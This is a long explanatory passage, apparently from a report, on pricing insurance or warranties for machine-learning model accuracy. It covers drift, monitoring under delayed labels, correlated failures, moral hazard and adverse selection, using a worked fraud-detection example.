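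In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had agents follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of trials with eight links. A constant failure rate per step would imply about 76% with 16 links, but it succeeded in only 13%. The failure rate per step was roughly constant in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, while the others had a threshold or cliff. Even so, accuracy on individual steps in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

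One reason may be that mistakes lead to more mistakes. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain part of the difference, since they cause both the first failure and the next.

Mittal tested mostly older models on artificial tasks, and Zhao used two open models, so the numbers won't carry over to the best current agents. The general problem probably still applies to them, because a success rate on short tasks can't show whether performance drops sharply on longer ones. An insurer would need test results for tasks as long as those it covers.

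### How far a smooth decline can be extrapolated

Extrapolation is most likely to work for sorting papers by subject, where most models lost little accuracy, and for the forum classifier, whose performance declined gradually. Even in these cases, a forecast needs a long record. Suppose a fraud model's miss rate had been rising by about 0.1 percentage points a month. With 1,000 cases a month, chance alone moves the monthly rate by about 0.95 points, so the trend is hard to measure. The table shows what the vendor could conclude, and what it should expect to pay under a new one-year contract if retraining first brings the miss rate back to 10%.

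| Length of record | 95% range for the monthly rise | Time to reach 12% | Expected payout in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | −0.06 to 0.26 points | 8 months or longer, possibly never | Up to about $18,000 |
| Two years | 0.045 to 0.155 points | 13 to 44 months | About $800 to $5,500 |

If a model decays by exactly 0.1 points a month, the expected payout is about $2,300. Retraining every quarter would reduce that to about $500 if it returned the rate to 10% each time. A model with no decay would still have an expected payout of about $360 because of chance variation. A vendor that can measure smooth decline and retrain would therefore pay little for it.

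Sudden breaks do more harm and can ruin the estimate of the trend. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases for ten months and 20% for the next two. A straight line fitted to that year turns the single jump into a steady rise of 0.7 percentage points a month and forecasts a miss rate of 24% a year later. If the two bad months came first instead, the line would forecast a miss rate below zero.

The vendor can avoid this by estimating the trend from months without abrupt changes and counting those changes separately. The three-month shift priced earlier, at a 10% yearly chance, adds $12,000 to the expected payout, more than five times the cost of the smooth decline above. The vendor can't get the frequency of abrupt changes from the studies of ageing, because Vela and colleagues excluded them from their data, and Holzinger and Colletti's decay scores are averages over many years.

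## Whether a loss of accuracy can be detected before losses mount

A vendor that can't predict when abrupt shifts will begin may still be able to shorten their effects. If a shift doubles the fraud model's miss rate, the vendor owes $40,000 a month until someone notices the problem and repairs the model. The vendor sees incoming orders and the model's scores immediately, but it learns which orders were fraudulent only weeks or months later. Many monitoring methods therefore use the orders and scores to detect early signs of trouble.

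### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The most common monitoring measure in financial services is the population stability index (PSI), according to Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a study of monitoring when outcomes arrive late. The vendor divides an input's values into bins and compares each bin's share of cases now with its share in older reference data:

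PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

The index is zero if the shares haven't changed, and analysts usually treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. Solozobov points out that this threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rate.

This example applies the index to the share of foreign orders and assumes that fraud is equally common among foreign and domestic orders. If the foreign share doubles from 20% to 40%, the index is 0.2 × ln 2 − 0.2 × ln 0.75, or 0.196. That is just too low to trigger an alarm, although the model now misses 150 frauds a month and the vendor owes $15,000. The miss rate already reaches the contract's 12% threshold at a foreign share of 28%, where the index is only 0.035. If the foreign share instead fell to 5%, the index would be 0.23 and the alarm would go off, even though the miss rate would have improved to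 about 6%. A vendor that knows its miss rate for each group would do better to set an alarm on the foreign share.

Small samples can make the index raise false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, monitored a standard dataset on adults' incomes for 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. The index raised an alarm every day with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300. With ten bins, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 divided by the number of records, which is 0.18 for 50 records. The shop would avoid this problem if it monitored its orders, which number more than 3,000 a day, but not if it monitored its 33 daily fraud cases.

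The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions without using bins, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size. It also detected the largest simulated shift, a 20-year change in age, on up to 90% of days. Another method in the same study had very few false alarms but detected almost none of the real shifts, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a monitor works.

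Input monitors can also be slow if they average over a long window. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) reports on a monitor that compared 30-day windows of scans around the start of a state of emergency. The monitor missed 27 of 479 windows if the shift is counted as starting on the day of the declaration, and none if it is counted as starting 30 days later, because the early windows still contained mostly older scans.

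Solozobov tested a combination of monitors on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial shifts and withholding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitors detected every covariate shift and every mixed shift, but no concept shift that left the inputs unchanged. No monitor of inputs could detect such a concept shift, whatever its size, because the inputs are the same with or without it. The perfect score on the other shifts depends on how large the artificial shifts were.

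### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A vendor can also estimate the miss rate without labels, from the probabilities of fraud that the model assigns. In a normal month the shop approves 98,700 orders and blocks 1,300. If the probabilities add up to 100 for the approved orders and 900 for the blocked ones, the model missed an estimated 100 of 1,000 frauds, or 10%. When foreign orders double, the sum for approved orders rises to 150 and the estimated miss rate rises to 15%.

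This works only while the model's scores match the actual frequency of fraud, and a concept shift can break that match. If thieves begin placing orders that the model scores as safe, the scores stay the same and so does the 10% estimate. Solozobov notes that such estimates typically overstate a model's performance during a concept shift.

Even without a concept shift, errors in estimated performance can be too large for a contract with a margin of two percentage points. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several estimation methods on heart images with artificial shifts, looking only at the two rarest classes. Estimates from the model's raw confidence were off by 15.1 points on average. Adjusting the confidence scores reduced the error to 9.8 points, and adjusting them separately for each class reduced it to 4.4.

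*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a method for estimating a detector's performance without labels. Its errors stayed mostly below 10 points and didn't clearly grow as the detector's predictions shifted. The method compares current predictions with the mix of labels in the training data. That mix is a stable reference, but it could mislead if fraud became more common. An estimate within 10 points could reveal a collapse in accuracy, but it couldn't show whether the miss rate was 10% or 15%.

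### Separating new customers from broken data

A model's inputs can change because customers have changed or because the system records their data wrongly. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If people listen less, more of them will leave. If the system fails to match people to their listening records and fills in zeros, recorded listening also falls, but the number of people who leave does not rise.

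Existing ways to estimate accuracy without new labels tend to assume one of these causes. Weighting past cases assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport pairs new cases with old labelled ones and carries the labels over, which assumes that only the recorded values changed. Leest and colleagues tested both methods in three situations. The table shows the average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

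| What changed | Assuming no change | Weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changed, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

Leest and colleagues instead reproduce each change on old data with known answers. They first copy the fault, for example by blanking the same share of records. They then weight the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the fault didn't affect, and measure how well the model performs. For the music service with missing data, the resulting accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for weighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change.

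The method requires engineers to have identified the fault, and it still can't detect every drop. In a 12-week illustration where labels arrived after 37 days, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled. The artificial faults hadn't caused that fall. A warranty vendor would most want warning of this kind of event.

The distinction also affects who pays, because the Armilla terms exclude failures caused by missing or inaccurate data. A shop might have no claim if its own records broke, but might have one if its customers changed. The number of records a fault affects is a poor guide to its share of the loss. In week 6 of the illustration, a failed match affected many records, but repairing it would have improved performance very little.

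Once labels arrive, the parties can divide a loss of accuracy between its causes more precisely. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares a model's errors on inputs that are common in both periods, which separates a change in the mix of inputs from a change in the correct answers. If the fraud model's miss rate rose from 10% to 17% while the foreign share of fraud rose from 20% to 28%, the new mix would explain two points of the increase. The other five would come from higher miss rates within the foreign and domestic groups.

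*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides a drop in performance among more causes, but its method needs a diagram of which variables influence which. The paper shows that two different causes can produce the same drop, and that data alone can't generally reveal the right diagram. A vendor and customer who wanted to settle claims this way would have to agree on the diagram in advance.

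### How many labelled cases a test needs

Labelled outcomes avoid most of these ambiguities. A simple test counts the misses among n labelled fraud cases and raises an alarm if there are too many. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% and have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₀ to p₁, the vendor needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The table applies this to the fraud model, whose usual miss rate is 10%. The last column assumes a 90-day wait for each order's label and includes the payouts that build up while the vendor waits and collects enough cases.

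| New miss rate | Labelled fraud cases needed | Time to collect them | Payout before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,470 | 6 weeks | $9,000 |
| 15% | 250 | 8 days | $49,000 |
| 20% | 70 | 2 days | $123,000 |

For a large shift, almost all of the delay comes from waiting for labels. A shop with ten times as many fraud cases would cut the two days to a few hours but would still wait 90 days for labels. A small shift takes much longer to confirm, but it costs the vendor only about $2,050 a month.

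*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) demonstrates the same problem with a simulated mental-health model. When labels were available immediately, an alarm based on the model's precision went off soon after performance began to fall, but when they arrived a month late, it never went off. The simulation lasted only 20 steps and the delay took up 18 of them, so the result mainly shows how little time remained after the labels arrived.

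The vendor can look for a loss of accuracy before every dispute is in. If disputes arrive evenly over 90 days, it normally receives about 100 a month. After the miss rate doubles, it receives about 17 extra in the first month and 50 extra in the second. The monthly count normally varies by about 10 by chance, so the vendor could have an 80% chance of noticing the change after roughly 40 days, when the shift has cost about $53,000. But the vendor can't tell from the count alone whether the model has got worse or fraud has increased, and the count would also change if customers started complaining sooner or later.

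Some labels never arrive because the model's own decision prevents anyone from learning the correct label, as when a shop blocks an order. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem, called censoring, from delay. Delay alone makes an accuracy estimate out of date, while censoring can bias it.

The same work covers audits, in which someone seeks labels for a chosen sample. The shop could pay people to investigate approved orders at random, but only about one in 1,000 is fraudulent, so detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 7,900 reviews. At $2 each, the reviews would cost about $16,000, much less than a month of undetected losses. But repeating the audit every month would cost about $190,000 a year, while a three-month shift with a 10% chance of occurring each year has an expected cost of only $12,000 a year.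 An audit makes more sense after another monitor has raised an alarm.

### Checking repeatedly without constant false alarms

A vendor that tests a model every month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that can be checked after every label without raising the chance of a false alarm.

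1. Use the test data to calculate an upper bound on the model's original error rate.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower bound on its current error rate. This bound must be valid at every check simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than an agreed tolerance.

If the error rate hasn't risen by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. This holds even if the data keep changing, and the vendor doesn't have to say what kind of shift to expect. For a warranty, the vendor could replace the upper bound and tolerance with the contract's 12% threshold.

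Some of the bounds come from an imaginary betting game. In a simplified version for the fraud model, a player starts with $1 and bets that the miss rate is above 10%. Each missed fraud doubles the player's money, and each caught fraud reduces it to eight-ninths of its value. If the miss rate is exactly 10%, the game is fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%, so the vendor can raise an alarm at $20. If the miss rate is 20%, the alarm takes about 75 cases on average, hardly more than the single test requires.

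But if the shift begins after a year of normal operation, the player will already have lost almost everything. The vendor can instead start a new game with every case and raise an alarm when any game reaches its target. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a proof that the average number of cases before a false alarm is then at least the target in dollars. A $20 target guarantees an average of only 20 cases, less than a day's worth. To average at least a year between false alarms, the vendor needs a $12,000 target. With that target, the vendor would detect a 20% miss rate after about 220 labelled cases, or a week's worth. A game designed to detect a rise to 12% would need about 4,500 cases, or four and a half months' worth.

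Testing outcomes also avoids alarms over harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and then distorted the digits in several ways. Moving the digits looked like the mildest distortion to a person, but it was the only one that consistently caused a harmful loss of accuracy. An alarm based on how different the images looked could easily have gone off for the wrong distortion.

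Small shifts remain hard to detect. In an experiment with requests to a digital assistant, *Available Guardrails* turned a fraction of confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Its monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. When 2.5% of those answers became errors, the monitor detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

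One likely reason is that the monitor had to divide its allowance for false alarms among all those checks. In the fraud example, a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 950 labelled cases to detect a rise from 10% to 12.5%. Dividing the 5% equally among 80 checks raises the number needed for any one check to about 2,500.

*KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM, which adds up deviations and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit, to watch for a growing gap in a clinical model's performance between patient groups. The method detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after an average of about 3,000 patients, but also raised 27 false alarms. In a smaller experiment, raising the limit increased the average delay from 1.25 to 5.25 monitoring windows, while the number of shifts detected stayed at four of six. The paper recommends choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrating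 the monitor on the population where it will be used.

### A test on motor-insurance prices

Insurers face the same choice with their own pricing models. Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich (2025), in *Model Monitoring*, designed a procedure that first tests whether a model still ranks customers correctly by risk, then whether its predicted claim rates are still right. They used the characteristics of French motor-insurance customers but simulated the claims, so that they knew the true risks.

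Three scenarios raised claim rates for drivers over 30, with larger increases at older ages. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a change in ranking performance at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed.

| Increase in claims at age 60 | p-value of the ranking test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| 15% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.02 |

At the usual 5% level, the test missed the smallest increase even with 67,801 policies. Brauer and colleagues simulated each scenario 1,000 times and found that this level missed too many shifts. They suggest that a level of 32% or higher may be better, depending on the size of shift that matters, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review, while a missed shift leaves a bad model in use. In the fraud example, detecting a rise to 12% would take about 430 cases instead of 1,470 if a 32% false-alarm rate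 were accepted.

The two parts of the procedure detect different changes. When claim rates rose by 10% for everyone, the test of predicted claim rates detected the rise (p = 0.004), but the ranking test did not (p = 0.72) because the order of the customers hadn't changed. A fraud vendor that monitored only how well its model ranked orders could likewise miss a change that made its blocking threshold wrong.

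A change in bookkeeping can also look like a loss of accuracy. When Brauer and colleagues split some policy records into shorter periods, the fitted model did not change, but its ranking score fell from 0.289 to 0.277, about one standard deviation. A warranty should therefore specify both the metric and how the parties prepare the data.

Even a good test may detect a shift too late if an insurer sets prices once a year. Brauer and colleagues describe an insurer that decides in 2025 whether to reuse a model for 2026, with 2024 as its latest complete year of data. A shift that began in January 2025 would not appear in the 2024 data and could affect prices for two years before the next decision.

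### Responding before the labels arrive

An early alarm helps only if the vendor can respond to it. Retraining a model to detect a new method of fraud requires labelled examples of that method, so label delay can slow the repair as well as the detection. Solozobov adds that regulated institutions need time to check and approve a new model, and that confirming a possible problem can take more than six months after it is detected.

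The vendor can respond sooner by making the model act only on cases where it is more reliable. *Available Guardrails* tested this on the digital assistant, aiming for 90% of its answers to be correct. When 30% of requests fell outside the assistant's scope, only 75.3% of its answers were correct. Weighting past cases by the exact change in the mix of requests raised this to 93.5%, but the assistant then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of those answers were correct, below the target.

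Weighting can't correct a concept shift, so the assistant needed new labels. When 5% of its confident, correct answers were turned into errors, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, but the assistant answered only about half of all requests. When 10% were turned into errors, it answered none. A fraud vendor could similarly send doubtful orders to human reviewers until it had enough labels to retrain.

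### What detection does to the price

The vendor can detect a large change in the mix of orders within days if it monitors the right input. If a concept shift leaves the orders looking the same, the vendor will detect it only when disputes arrive. It may never detect a rise from 10% to 11% during a one-year contract, because a monitor with one false alarm a year would need about 17 months of cases, but that rise costs the vendor only about $400 a month. Large shifts can also go undetected for the whole contract if outcomes take years to arrive, as with loan defaults.

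The price depends on how long a shift lasts, which is the time to detect it plus the time to repair it. Under the earlier assumptions about expenses and capital, each extra month adds $7,600 to the premium if the yearly chance of a shift is 10%, and $14,800 if it is 30%. The table assumes that every shift doubles the miss rate and that a repair takes one month. In the last row, the shift continues until the contract ends.

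| First reliable evidence | Time to detection | Premium at 10% | Premium at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the mix of orders | 1 week | $15,600 | $24,600 |
| Early disputes | 6 weeks | $25,100 | $43,100 |
| Complete disputes | 3 months | $36,500 | $65,300 |
| Outcomes known only after the contract | None | $63,700 | $114,900 |

A vendor with an input monitor still can't assume the cheapest row applies, because it doesn't know how visible the next shift will be. Suppose the yearly chance of a shift is 10%, and the vendor detects half of all shifts within a week and the other half only after three months. The premium is then about $31,500, which is $5,000 less than if every shift took three months to detect. Detecting every shift within a week would save $20,900. Detecting only half of them early saves so little because the hidden shifts still account for the worst 5% of years, which determine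 how much capital the vendor must hold. The share of hidden shifts is also hard to estimate from past fraud, because thieves who learn what the monitor detects can avoid it.

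## Whether failures are independent and accidental enough to pool

A vendor with one fraud contract needs enough capital to cover a bad year at one shop. An insurer with many contracts needs less capital for each, as long as the bad years come at different times. This pooling works if losses are mostly independent and accidental, meaning that neither the insurer nor the customer causes them.

### One hundred contracts

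Suppose an insurer covers 100 contracts like the example, each with a 10% yearly chance of a shift that costs $120,000. The expected total is $1.2 million a year, however the losses are related. The standard deviation of the total is

L × √[n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)].

Here n is the number of contracts, p is the chance of a loss on each and L is the size of that loss. The correlation between losses on any two contracts, ρ, is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The standard deviation of the total loss is $0.36 million if losses are independent and $3.6 million if they always occur together. In the second case, the insurer has a 10% chance of losing $12 million and a 90% chance of losing nothing.

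Real portfolios probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance of an event that breaks all 100 models at once, such as an epidemic that changes how everyone shops. Each model also has about an 8% chance of failing on its own, so the total for each is still 10%. The table uses the earlier 10% cost of capital and leaves out the small losses from chance and test error.

| Portfolio | Standard deviation | Average loss in the worst 5% of years | Capital charge per contract |
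|---|---|---|---|
| One contract | $36,000 | $120,000 | $10,800 |
| 100 independent contracts | $0.36 million | $2.0 million | $800 |
| 100 contracts with a 2% chance of a common shift | $1.58 million | $5.9 million | $4,700 |
| 100 contracts that always shift together | $3.6 million | $12 million | $10,800 |

The common shift causes only a fifth of the expected losses in the third row, but it makes the capital charge almost six times as large as for independent contracts. Selling 10,000 contracts instead of 100 would reduce the standard deviation from 30% of expected losses to 3% if the contracts were independent, but only from 131% to 129% with the common shift.

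The insurer could easily mistake correlated failures for independent ones, because the claims look independent until an event causes many failures at once. If such an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 85% chance that it never happens in eight years, which is about as long as Munich Re has sold AI cover.

### What models have in common

The most obvious common cause is a shared product. If one vendor supplies all 100 shops, a new method of theft that works at one shop will probably work at the others, much as a single design flaw affected a whole line of game consoles. Models from different vendors can also share a component. According to Urosevic, Michael Berger of Munich Re warned that foundation models introduce "a common element between different AI models and different companies". Models built on the same foundation model could repeat its errors. Berger compared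 the resulting accumulation of losses to that from natural catastrophes or cyber attacks.

Reinsurers normally limit such losses by spreading their business across countries and industries, since an earthquake in Japan doesn't damage factories in Germany. That may not work for AI failures. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the reinsurance broker expects flaws in widely used models to cause losses across sectors and regions at once. CSIS compares this to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which conventional software failed at many companies simultaneously. It also quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes this concentration as the only new problem among the boundary cases it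 examines, and treats model drift as a risk that insurers already cover.

Berger gave no figure for how often models built on the same foundation fail together, and CSIS believes that no insurer has priced this risk credibly. The 27 separately written programs often failed together, which is a reason not to assume that different vendors' models fail independently.

An insurer could estimate how much two fraud models' failures overlap by replaying the same 40 past fraud methods against both. Suppose each model fails on six methods. If the failures were independent, the models should share about one. If they share five, the correlation is about 0.8, and the insurer should treat the two contracts almost as one. This test measures whether the same attack would break both models, which matters more for a warranty than whether they make the same mistakes on ordinary orders. It doesn't measure whether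 thieves would attack both shops in the same year.

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research institute, describe several ways for AI losses to accumulate in a report of September 2026. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, summarizes them. They apply to a fraud warranty to different degrees:

- A universal attack exploits the same weakness in many AI systems. For fraud models, this could be a way of disguising orders that works against most of them.
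- Common model dependency means that many customers rely on the same foundation model or cloud provider, so one failure reaches them all.
- AI can be a force multiplier for existing attacks, for example by making deceptive emails more convincing. Thieves could then hijack more accounts at every shop in the same month, even if the shops' models had nothing in common.
- A legal shock is a ruling that makes a widespread practice unlawful. It would affect an accuracy warranty only indirectly, for example if a privacy ruling stopped all vendors from using an important input.

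If the insurer knows which contracts share a cause of failure, it can limit how many it sells in each such group. Suppose it divides its 100 contracts equally among ten unrelated tasks, such as fraud detection and battery testing, and the contracts within each task always shift together. The capital charge is then about $2,750 per contract, roughly a quarter of the charge for a single contract. But if the models are all built on four foundation models, and those built on the same one fail together, there are only four groups and the charge is about $5,000 per contract.

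Governments have sometimes taken on the part of a risk that private insurers can't pool. CSIS cites American nuclear plants in 1957 and terrorism cover in Britain in 1993, and recommends preparing a similar federal backstop for AI catastrophes. An accuracy warranty is less likely to need one, because the vendor can cap its payments. If each of the 100 contracts capped payments at $60,000 a year, the vendor would pay at most $6 million a year.

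### Whether drift is an accident

Insurers normally cover fortuitous losses, meaning those that happen by chance. The American Bar Association article argues that model underperformance meets this test and the other usual ones. Unlike with a bet, the customer can only lose from underperformance. The parties can measure the loss in money, and the insurer can estimate its probability by comparing the model's past or test performance with the threshold. The shortfall often results from drift, which the article calls "by definition unanticipated".

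We can't tell from a definition whether the parties to a contract foresaw a change. Vendors can expect some decline, since Vela and colleagues found that models got worse with age in 91% of their cases. But insurers can cover kinds of loss that everyone expects. Life insurers cover deaths because the time of death is uncertain and the policyholder rarely chooses it. For a model, the useful test is how much control the parties have over whether and when it falls short, which varies with the cause.

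#### Customers who change how they use the model

The shop decides whether to sell abroad, which can raise the miss rate above 12%. The shop would keep the profit from the new sales while the vendor paid for the extra fraud. The limit on the foreign share described earlier removes that incentive.

Other choices are less visible. Suppose the shop pays $3,000 a month for a service that identifies each customer's device, and the model uses the result as an input. Without it, the model would miss 20 more frauds a month, costing $10,000 in total. In a normal month with 100 misses, the shop would bear that whole loss, so it keeps the service. But once a shift has raised misses to 200, the vendor pays for every additional one. The shop could then save $3,000 a month by canceling the service and lose nothing.

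This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The contract's threshold protects the vendor in ordinary months but not during a shift, when the vendor is already paying. If the warranty covered only 60% of each extra miss, canceling the service would cost the shop $4,000, so the shop would have a reason to keep it. The contract could also require the shop to keep using the service, but the vendor would then have to check that it did.

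#### Vendors who update or neglect the model

An insured vendor may also take less care. In the earlier retraining example, a vendor whose insurer paid 80% of the losses had no financial reason to retrain. A vendor could also release a version that approves more orders, which pleases its customers, and leave the insurer to pay for the additional fraud. To prevent this, an insurer can require the vendor to report each change and test the new version before release.

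An update by the owner of a foundation model is harder to classify. It is an accident from the vendor's side, because the vendor didn't choose it and may not know about it, but the owner made it deliberately and for everyone who uses the model at the same time. The American Bar Association article says that such updates complicate underwriting and require closer monitoring.

#### Thieves who adapt

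Theft is deliberate, but insurers can cover burglary because the burglar isn't their customer. New York's rules on guarantees for stolen cars likewise treat a theft as a fortuitous event. A fraud that the model misses can therefore be an accident for both the vendor and the shop.

The chance of a shift depends on how widely the model is used, because thieves gain more from defeating a model that many shops rely on. Suppose a new method gets 80 thefts a month, worth $40,000 in total, past the model at each shop. If the method costs $100,000 to develop and the vendor blocks it within a month, thieves would lose money using it against one shop but would take $4 million from 100 shops with the same model. A vendor's early record may therefore understate its later risk, because thieves had less reason to study its model when it had few customers. Wide use also means that an attack can cause losses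 at many shops at the same time.

The direction of an attack is easier to predict than its date. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, use an equation from evolutionary game theory to describe how people copy whatever succeeds. They apply it to the share of each correct answer, but it can also describe a choice between kinds of fraud:

new share = old share × success rate of that kind / average success rate.

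In the fraud example, 80% of cases are domestic and 20% are foreign. The model misses 5% of domestic cases and 30% of foreign ones, or 10% overall. After one round of copying, the domestic share falls to 0.8 × 5/10, or 40%, and the foreign share rises to 60%. The model then misses 20% of all fraud, and the vendor owes $40,000 a month. After a second round, 90% of cases are foreign and the model misses 27.5% of all fraud.

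The model still misses the same share of each kind of fraud, so this is a covariate shift, but not a random one. The test data already showed what thieves needed to know, that foreign fraud is easier. An insurer could allow for this by looking at the model's worst group. If thieves only move between the two known kinds of fraud, the miss rate can't exceed 30%, and the vendor can't owe more than $90,000 a month. An insurer that assumed the mix was as likely to improve as to worsen would charge too little.

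#### People who respond to the model's decisions

Honest people also adapt to how a model scores them. Chen and colleagues describe a loan applicant with $20,000 in savings and $40,000 in debt. The model subtracts ten points for each unit of debt but adds only five for each unit of savings, so the applicant raises their score by using all the savings to pay off half the debt. Their debt still exceeds their savings by $20,000, as it did before.

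The effect on accuracy depends on whether paying off debt makes someone a safer borrower. If it does, and people with a given set of inputs repay as often as before, only the mix of applicants has changed. If it merely improves the score, applicants who look safe will default more often than they used to. Researchers studying strategic behavior had generally assumed that people change their inputs without changing the correct answer, but Chen and colleagues also study cases in which the answer changes.

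Ben-David's bound provably still holds after people respond to a model, but it is harder to use before a sale because the new inputs don't exist until the vendor deploys the model and people react to it. Under an ordinary shift, the vendor can collect new inputs and estimate how far they have moved.

Retraining may not end the shift, because people will respond to the new model too. Other researchers have studied whether repeated retraining eventually leads to the model that performs best on the data it brings about. Chen and colleagues note that guaranteeing this generally requires either assumptions about how people respond or several rounds of deployment to learn how they do.

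When a lender's model leads applicants to change their behavior, the resulting shift is hard to call an accident, because the vendor could have expected some reaction and partly controls it. For example, publishing the scoring rules makes it easier for applicants to adapt, so an insurer could treat publication as a change in risk that the vendor has to report. But excluding every shift that follows from the model's use would be unreasonable, because almost any shift in lending or fraud could have some connection to the model.

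### Who buys the cover

An insurer can also face adverse selection before anyone signs, when the customers most likely to claim are the most eager to buy and the insurer can't tell them apart from the others.

Suppose half of all vendors have a 5% yearly chance of a shift that causes a $120,000 loss, and half have a 15% chance. Their expected yearly losses are $6,000 and $18,000, so an insurer that can't distinguish them might charge everyone the average of $12,000. If each vendor is willing to pay up to 50% more than its expected loss, the safer vendors will pay at most $9,000 and won't buy. The insurer is left with the riskier vendors, loses an average of $6,000 a year on each, and has to raise its price to $18,000 to break even.

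It could instead offer two contracts, one that covers all losses for $18,000 and one that covers 40% of them for $2,400. A safer vendor values the partial cover at $3,600 and buys it. A riskier vendor values full cover at $27,000 and partial cover at $10,800, so it buys full cover, which leaves it $9,000 better off rather than $8,400. Each vendor's choice reveals its risk. But safer vendors must bear 60% of their own losses because they can't prove that they are safe.

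There is some evidence of adverse selection in AI insurance generally. The Geneva Association (2025) surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries about generative AI and found that firms that used it heavily or had already suffered severe failures were more interested in cover. Carrier Management (2025) reports this as a warning that adverse selection is highly likely, while the association, in its own summary, says only that the survey "hints at" it. The more cautious reading seems right, because insurers can ask about heavy use and past failures and charge for them. These cause adverse selection only if customers can hide them.

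Many insurers don't yet collect such information. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, which found that insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. The Geneva Association suggests requiring model audits, outside certification, regular reports and restrictions on use. These terms address both problems, because an audit before the sale helps separate good risks from bad ones, and later reports show whether the customer still takes care.

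An accuracy warranty suits such terms because it already depends on test data and a log of live results. But a vendor may still know that it plans to lay off its fraud researchers, or that thieves have begun discussing its model on an online forum. A duty to disclose these facts helps only if the insurer can later prove the vendor knew them.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published a list of criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied nine of them to generative AI. It marked each green for minimal challenges, yellow for some challenges, or red for a violation of insurability under traditional models.

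CSIS gives two different accounts of the result. In its main discussion, it rates three criteria red (maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry), five yellow and one green. In its key judgments, it lists loss frequency instead of average loss as the third failure and says the other six criteria are all at risk. The Geneva Association (2025) supports the main discussion, since its summary singles out the same three criteria.

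The table compares the association's concerns about generative AI with the fraud contract.

| Criterion | Concern about generative AI | The fraud contract |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Without systematic validation, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | Chance errors are random, but shifts partly follow the choices of thieves, the shop and the vendor |
| Maximum possible loss | One failure could disrupt many services | $440,000 a month for each shop, or less with a cap |
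| Average loss | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be very costly | $500 for each miss above the threshold |
| Loss frequency | Few data and many different uses | Misses are common, but large shifts are rare |
| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to verify risks and controls | The insurer can test the model and inspect the log |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, which small firms may be unable to afford | The price depends on the unknown frequency and duration of shifts |
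| Acceptable limits | Insurers hesitate to offer large amounts of cover | The parties can agree on a cap |
| Public policy | Harmful or biased content | No obvious conflict |
| Legal permissibility | Unsettled law on copyright and liability | A regulator might treat the vendor's promise as unlicensed insurance |

The fraud contract does much better on the three criteria with red marks. CSIS illustrates the problem of average loss with cases that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. An insurer can't base a premium on the average claim when losses vary this much, but the parties to a warranty choose the payment for each miss.

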